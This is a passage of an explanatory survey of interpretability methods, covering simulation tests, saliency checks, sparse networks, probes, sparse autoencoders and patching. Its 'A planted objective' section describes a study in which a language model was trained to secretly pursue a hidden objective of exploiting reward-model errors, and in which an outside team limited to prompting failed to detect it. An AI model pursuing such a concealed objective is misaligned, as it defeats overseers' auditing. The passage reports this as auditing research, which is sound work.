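Readers often look at the inputs that activate a neuron or feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. These examples leave out weaker activations, which can matter. In the list-nesting circuit that Gao and colleagues found, one channel is weakly active for shallow lists and strongly active for deeply nested ones, so the top examples alone would suggest a detector for deep nesting. Feature visualisation has a similar limit because it generates an artificial input that activates a part as strongly as possible, much as Google's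 researchers generated their dumbbells. Readers may also inspect code extracted from the network.

Experimenters can test whether looking at any of this helps by asking people to predict what the model will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this with 3,800 people across four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw the multipliers ("clear") or didn't ("black box"). The model's prediction for nearly every apartment was the same in all four conditions, so only the presentation could make a difference.

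In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, people who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But people who saw the clear eight-feature model guessed worse than everyone else, including those who saw no multipliers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but the result recurred in a second experiment with 750 new participants.

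The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see that multiplier stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual layouts, and the difference essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople. Specialists might do better, but in a neural network they have far more than eight numbers to look at.

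Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran similar tests on neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 inputs with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and repeated the predictions. The change in accuracy measured the explanations' effect. In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input with its output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input.

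Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of inputs that the network got right and inputs that it got wrong, so participants couldn't predict the network's outputs just by giving the true answer. They also tested participants on inputs that hadn't been explained to them, because an explanation can reveal the output.

Thirty-two undergraduates gave over 2,100 answers. Before seeing explanations, they predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for records. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy by 11 points on records (with a margin of error of 9) but only 1 point on reviews. A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (with a margin of 8.6). Only the 11-point and 9.5-point gains were statistically significant. Since the published results contain 20 such comparisons,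 we would expect about one significant result by chance.

Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped on the counterfactual test. A combination of four methods was among the best rated but didn't clearly improve test results. Asking people whether they understand a network is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews one in which highlighting parts of a picture didn't help people predict the behavior of a network that answers questions about pictures, and another in which some explanations of text were useful. It also changes the design, alternating study and testing because Hase and Bansal reported that participants had trouble remembering what they studied.

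### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* highlights the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output. The simplest kind takes the score S that the network gives to a class, such as "bird", and calculates how much a slight change in each pixel of the image x would change it:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

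In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They then trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

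The plain gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed. Guided backpropagation maps did not change in the first test, however much of the network the researchers randomised. In the second test they changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

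*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a problem with the tests: their results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map marks as important and measuring the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient on this test. Part of the reason for the conflict is a common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, which contains the factor

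(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the values within a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. If the maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero, so they count as very different. A method that produces noisy maps, as gradient methods do, can therefore pass the randomisation test just because of the noise.

The other part of the reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after the randomisation.

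Binder and colleagues accept that a good saliency map must depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by the randomisation test or rejecting a method on that basis alone. Their objection doesn't support judging maps by eye, because an edge detector's output can look as convincing as a real explanation.

### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to make networks easier to read in the first place. Barnett discusses an early attempt by Mike Wu and colleagues called tree regularisation. They fit a decision tree to the network's answers, count the average number of questions the tree asks, and train the network to minimise

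prediction loss + λ × average number of questions

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages behaviour that only a complicated tree could imitate. Gradient descent can't work directly with a count of questions, so a second network learns to estimate it, which nearly doubles the training time.

Barnett reports that the resulting networks perform much better than decision trees trained directly on the task. But the tree agrees with the network on only about 85 to 90% of inputs. When a commenter asked what to do if something goes wrong on an input where they disagree, Barnett had no good answer. He hoped instead that a penalty of this general kind would make networks easier to inspect.

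In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published sparse transformers that can be studied directly instead of through a stand-in. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

To measure how readable this makes a network, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted its training data equally well. When they ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

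A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also chose three circuits that looked simple and read them by hand, spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the researchers think someone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. The list-nesting circuit is much messier, with 283 connections in its main channels and another 1,217 in parts that the researchers left out of their description.

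The researchers could still use what they had learned from the circuit to fool the network. The circuit averages over all the preceding text, so an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list made the network close the list as if it were nested. Like Hase and Bansal's participants, the researchers were predicting behaviour on new inputs. But they had also trained the network and spent a day on the circuit, and nobody has shown that an outsider could do the same.

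The method takes an enormous amount of computing power. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse networks ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one. Translating that change to the dense network made it much more likely to output a single mark. The effect was weaker on the only other task they tried.

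### Extracting a program

Michaud and colleagues convert finished networks into code. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry forward a vector called the hidden state as their memory. Their system, MIPS, works in four steps:

1. Find the smallest network that does the task with perfect accuracy.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form, leaving its behaviour unchanged.
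3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate how each state and input lead to the next state and output, and search for the simplest formulas that fit.

When the task was to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which stand for two bits, the digit to write down and the carry. If b is the carry and c and d are the next digits, the extracted program computes

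new digit = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

where XOR gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. Adding 1 and 1 with no carry gives digit 0 and carry 1, just as in addition on paper. The researchers used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. This is the kind of assurance that Flint found missing when he considered a sorting network that had only passed tests. But the proof is about the program, and we would need a further argument that the network matches it on inputs longer than those tested.

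MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS failed on balanced brackets, even though the network had learned that task perfectly. It generally does poorly when the hidden states are noisy or when the network stores information in continuous quantities.

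Extracted code isn't always readable. For one task, the network had to add the last five numbers in a list. Without the second step, MIPS produced a program with five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483, and with updates such as `a = -b + c + 190`. With that step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. A person could step through either program and get the right answer, but would have trouble recognising the first as a sum.

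### When a language model does the reading

Each circuit takes a day to read, so researchers can't read much of a network themselves and have begun to use language models to do it. A model processes text that activates a neuron or feature and generates a short label for that neuron or feature. Researchers commonly score the label by how well a second model can use it to predict where the neuron or feature will be active. This is a simulation test with a model in place of a human reader. A label can score well even if the part it describes has no effect on the network's output.

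Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, label single weights and instead score the labels by the weights' effects on the network's predictions. They set a weight to zero, run the network on a body of text, and find the places where its predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each as a small Python function.

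To score a description, they remove the weight everywhere except where the description applies. *Recovery* is the share of the damage that this undoes. *Inverse* is the share undone by keeping the weight only where the description doesn't apply. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the network's average loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. If keeping it only in the rest of the text gives a loss of 2.009, inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The limit on how much text it can apply to rules out the description "always", which would get a perfect score.

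The language model might also describe a coincidence in the passages it read, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the scoring on new text. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score over ten further samples is reliably high.

| Network | Same text | New text | Robust rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, trained on code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
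| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero weights. In Pythia-70m, the language model found a passing description for about one weight in eight, but almost none of these held up reliably on new text. Someone who read only the descriptions and the passages behind them could not have known that. The results also support Gao and colleagues' claim that sparse training makes a network's parts more readable, although most weights in the sparse networks still have no reliable description.

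It is doubtful that this counts as inspection, because a language model reads the network and the person reads only a description of it. The evidence for the description is an ablation experiment. A sparse network with 40,000 nonzero weights would also have about 6,000 reliable descriptions at the highest rate in the table, far more than anyone could keep in mind. Each description covers only when a weight matters. For example, one weight in the sparse story network matters near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice". Someone who knows this would still need to find out what the weight does there before they could run that part of the network on paper.

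## Diagnosing internal structure

Researchers can establish that a network contains something without understanding how the network works. A complete diagnosis names a property, a place in the network, a range of inputs and a baseline. For the bracket network's depth probe, it might read: "On strings of up to 40 brackets, a linear classifier recovers the depth with 99% accuracy from activations after the first attention layer, and with 30% accuracy from activations before it." Researchers would still not know from this how the network computes the depth or whether any later layer uses it.

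### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher collects 10,000 nouns and verbs in context, half of each, and labels them. The next step is to run the model on the text and record the activation vector x at each labelled word in one layer. The researcher then trains a probe on 8,000 of these vectors and tests it on the other 2,000. The simplest probe is linear:

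score = w · x + b

probability of "noun" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training determines w and b. If x had only two entries, with x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability would be 82%.

A probe could reach 92% accuracy at telling nouns from verbs, where guessing would give 50%, by memorising from its own training data that "table" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb. The activations would only need to identify the word.

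Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In this example, the control task would be to toss a coin for each distinct word and label it "noun" or "verb" accordingly, wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Two probes might give these (invented) results:

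| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 92% | 62% | 30 points |
| Small neural network | 94% | 89% | 5 points |

The second probe is more accurate, but it can memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes nouns from verbs.

The choice of measure can also change where a researcher locates a property. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were substantially more selective.

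### Decodable but unused

A selective probe can still find information that the network doesn't use. Transformers usually add a vector encoding position to each token, so a probe on the bracket network's last position might perfectly distinguish strings with an odd number of brackets from those with an even number. Odd strings never balance, and the network rejects all of them because their final depth isn't zero. The probe's accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the network checks length, even though the network rejects every string the probe labels odd.

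*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes this kind of error as a mismatch between the quantity that researchers measure and the claim they make. More data or a better probe won't fix the mismatch, but an intervention can. In *amnesic probing*, researchers remove the property from the activations and see whether the output changes. If they removed the odd-even signal from the bracket network and its verdicts stayed the same, they would know that the network doesn't depend on that signal.

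### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for the number of spots they tested. If you test 1,000 spots at the usual 5% threshold, you should expect about 50 to pass by chance.

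*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many of the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests addresses the correlations but helps less with the probe, whose success may not be due to chance. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence carries some information about whether the sentence contains "wonderful" or "terrible".

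The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

When none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe.

For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing on 1,000 sentences, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the copies grew in later layers and a larger sample might have confirmed it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already available from the words themselves.

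The last test concerned reports that language models represent where places are. The evidence was that a linear probe can predict latitude and longitude from the activations on a place's name. In Pythia-160m, a small model, the token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the vectors passed through randomised layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the randomised ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. So the later layers do contribute, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited them with much that was already in the token vectors.

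The randomised copies in the geography test kept their trained token vectors, so the 45% also reflects what the model learned. The test therefore measures only what the layers contribute. Testing whether training contributed anything would require randomising the token vectors too. To test a claim that a particular neuron is special, a researcher could instead apply a random rotation to the activations, which scrambles the neurons but leaves a linear probe about as accurate as before.

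### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe can find only a property for which the researcher already has labels. Sparse autoencoders look for features without such a list. They rest on the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction, and that only a few are active at once. An activation vector would then be a sum

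x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are the directions of the features and most of the a's are zero. The autoencoder tries to recover this sum by computing

z = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z says how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

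The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct x exactly by activating the first direction at 3 and the second at 4, or by activating only the third at 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours using the third direction alone. It also favours a slight underestimate, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest when the third direction is activated at 4.95 rather than 5. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

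This loss does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards, so an autoencoder could find a short description of the activations that has little to do with the units the network computes with.

A *transcoder* has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again using only a few active features. It is a replacement model for a step of the computation, while a sparse autoencoder redescribes the activations at one point.

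Neither method labels the features it finds, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Scoring the labels by simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a test that needs less, called *fuzzing*. They mark the words that activate the feature in some passages and other words in the rest, then ask a language model to judge from the label which passages are marked correctly. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

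### Features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high automated interpretability score means that a feature came from training. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained sparse autoencoders on the trained model, on the model before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

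The labels scored near chance on the control, as they should. But the scores for the trained and random networks were similar, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model they overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers". In its top examples, the word referred to tennis coaches, simulators for practising tasks and a brand of running shoe. The feature responds to the word regardless of its meaning, which makes it easy to label. A random network can have such features because a sparse sum multiplied by a matrix is still a sparse sum. If x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, then Wx = (WD)z for any matrix W. The directions change, but the same few features are active. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs sparser, and leave open which effect explains their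 results.

To separate the trained networks from the random ones, they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In the random networks it stayed low. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

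Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not evidence of learned computation. They tested only one family of models, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks. They mention a study of chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts turn up rarely, so even raw text has a sparse structure that matches its meaning.

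### Random parts in the autoencoder

A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), used a trained network but made parts of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began with artificial activations, so that they knew the true features. They made each activation by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

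When all the features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered 3 out of 3,200, even though it accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. The best one recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A researcher who measured only the variance accounted for could not have known how few features the designs had recovered.

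Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted kinds. In the first, the feature directions were fixed at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder's weights were fixed at theirs, so chance largely determined which inputs activate each feature. In the third, the feature directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

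| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score of the labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Picking out known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These differences are small, but the third kind of autoencoder is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The restricted autoencoder can therefore learn a good deal. The other two kinds are stricter, but even with fixed directions the encoder can learn when each feature should be active, which is what the labels describe. So the results are strong evidence that these scores can't validate a set of features, but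 weaker evidence that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing beyond their random starting point.

### Stability under paraphrase

If a feature represents a meaning, it should usually stay active when someone rewords the sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small language models. They took sentences from Wikipedia text, chose a word with several senses in each, and reworded what came before it. The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym. The next replaced every content word, and the largest had a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after, using

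overlap = features in both lists / features in either list

Two lists of 20 that share 10 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

The "after" list comes from activations that an optimiser chose, not from an actual sentence. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the rewordings produced and treated every combination between each activation's lowest and highest values as a possible input. The optimiser then looked for the combination that changed the top 20 the most. The table gives the overlap it reached, averaged over layers.

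| Model | Instrument | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
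| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Many of the combinations within the limits may not correspond to any sentence, so these figures probably exaggerate how much an ordinary paraphrase changes the features. The paper's main illustration, a request for help to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, probably exaggerates it too. On the original sentence, four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concern biology. The optimiser searched for activations that would suppress those four, and all of them dropped out of the top eight, which would mislead an auditor who relies on them. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" didn't cause this by itself.

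Some of the instability also comes from the models. GPT-2's next-word prediction changes for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings, and in those cases a faithful list of features might well change too. Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to stay close to the model across the whole range of activations. This reduced the largest error they couldn't rule out by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute this to GPT-2 itself. It would help to repeat the comparison on real paraphrases and to report separately those that leave the model's prediction unchanged.

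### A chip with a known design

A method of diagnosis is easier to judge when someone already knows the answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the activity of its transistors.

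Some transistors seemed to be tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to light, but these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording also disabled 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,560 of them stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, because that game happened to use a simple operation, such as addition, that those transistors helped carry out. A neuroscientist might have wrongly called them "Donkey Kong transistors".

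Disabling a transistor is an intervention, and the experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needs. But with only three games to compare, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong could be mislabelled as having a function specific to that game. Tests on more programs would have exposed some of these errors. A trained network isn't organised like a chip, so the same methods might do better or worse on it. Still, a method that can't recover the design of a chip needs other evidence in its favour before anyone relies on it to describe a network. The artificial activations of Korznikov and colleagues provide a similar test for autoencoders.

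### Goals and beliefs

Known answers are hardest to get for the things people most want to diagnose in an AI system, such as its goals and beliefs. Suppose a researcher uses a list of true and false statements to train a probe to detect whether a network believes a statement. The labels record whether each statement is true, not whether the network believes it. If the network is right about 95% of the statements, a perfect detector of its beliefs would agree with the labels 95% of the time. A probe that detects something else, such as how often people repeat the statement, might agree with them just as often. To tell the two probes apart, the researcher has to know what the network believes about the other 5%, and that requires a definition of belief.

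Filan argued in 2020 that such a definition has to be *structural*, meaning that it refers to facts about a system that developers can easily learn before running it. He wanted developers to be able to tell, before deploying a system, whether it might try to cause human extinction. Definitions based on performance are no use for this because they depend on what the system does when it runs, and by then it could already be dangerous. With subjective definitions, which depend on an observer's beliefs or preferences, the observer doesn't know what to measure. On both grounds, he rejected a proposal to define an agent as a system whose behaviour we can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it comes close to maximising some objective.

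Filan thought that a subjective definition could sometimes lead to a structural one. Physicists can define temperature by how a system's energy changes with its entropy, a definition he regarded as depending on what an observer believes. They can also define it as the reading on a thermometer, and the two definitions agree for almost every system. Researchers have nothing like a thermometer for goals, and Filan admitted that nobody had given a satisfactory computational definition of belief or optimisation.

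A critic pointed out that most interpretability methods run the network on some inputs, so it is unclear what counts as examining it beforehand. Filan replied that what matters is whether the network's outputs can reach anything that could cause a catastrophe. That is a sensible rule for safe testing, but it weakens the original requirement. If developers may watch the system in a sandbox, they again need a reason to think its behaviour there predicts its behaviour elsewhere. The critic also thought a theory of ideal agents was the wrong tool for studying whatever training happens to produce. Filan answered that the theory need only cover very good agents, because developers could discard the rest. This works only if developers are willing to discard useful systems that the theory doesn't cover.

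### A planted objective

Researchers can test diagnostic methods without a general definition of a goal if they plant the goal themselves. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a *reward model*, a second network that imitates human ratings. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models and had not just learned to exploit particular errors.

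Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour.

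Four teams are too few to separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, or to show how much the autoencoders contributed. The training data also contained documents that described the errors outright, so a team could learn a lot by searching the data. A developer whose model had picked up an objective by accident would probably have no such documents.

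## Testing a claim by changing the network

Finding a structure in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To show that a part matters, a researcher has to change it and see how the network's behaviour changes. The result depends on what the researcher replaces the part with, which other parts can change in response, and how the researcher scores the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

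A part is *necessary* for a behaviour, over a stated range of inputs, if the behaviour disappears when a researcher removes the part's contribution. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when the researcher removes the contributions of everything else. If either of two parts can produce the behaviour without the other, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a researcher who removes one contribution at a time will wrongly conclude that neither part matters.

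Patching offers a second way to run both tests. It requires a *clean* input, which produces the behaviour, and a similar *corrupt* input, which does not. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four combinations:

| Input | Change | Result if the claim is right | Claim tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Ablate the part | Behaviour disappears | Necessity |
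| Clean | Ablate everything else | Behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupt | Patch in the part from the clean run | Behaviour appears | Sufficiency |
| Corrupt | Patch in everything else from the clean run | Behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

The two tests of sufficiency can give different results. When a researcher patches a part into a corrupt run, its clean signal can travel along any connection, including ones outside the claimed circuit. Ablating every connection outside the circuit confines the clean signal to the circuit.

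### What to put in a part's place

*Zero ablation* sets the part's activation to zero. It needs no other data, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron's activation always lies between 8 and 10, later parts may rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero then disturbs them even if the neuron carries no information about the task.

*Mean ablation* replaces the part's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the researcher has to choose inputs that differ in the property being tested.

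*Resampling ablation* is a form of patching that replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input, often one drawn at random. The part then has a value that it actually takes on some input. But the replacement carries specific information from that input, which may push the output towards a particular wrong answer, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

The choice of ablation method partly determines what the experiment tests. Miller and colleagues studied a small network, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head uses one connection only to get each character's position, which doesn't depend on what the characters are. Resampling that connection therefore changes nothing, while zero ablation erases the position and breaks the network. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on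 whether working out the position counts as part of the task. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, missed some of it. When Miller and colleagues treated the resampling circuit as correct instead and had the three methods search connection by connection, all of them recovered it perfectly.

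### Patching a path

Patching a whole attention head changes what every later part receives, so an effect on the output could have come by many routes. A researcher can instead patch a single connection, so that only one later part receives the new value. *Path patching*, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in the study described below, does this for a chosen set of routes:

1. Run the network on a corrupt input and save the head's activation.
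2. Run it on the clean input, but send the saved activation to the chosen receivers, along routes that pass through no other attention head.
3. Recompute everything after the receivers as usual, and measure the output.

If the receiver is the final output, this gives the head's direct effect. Testing every route separately would be even more precise, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

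### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One simple way to find the answer is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

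They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts, which corresponds to giving "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at only about 80%, presumably because words other than the two names can also score highest. The circuit therefore explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it outputs a name at all.

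For the corrupt input, Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

They worked backwards from the output. Path patching showed that only a few late heads affect it strongly, and they then looked for the heads that influence those. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

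| Heads | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Name Movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Movers (10.7, 11.10) | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Carry a signal to the last word that turns the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
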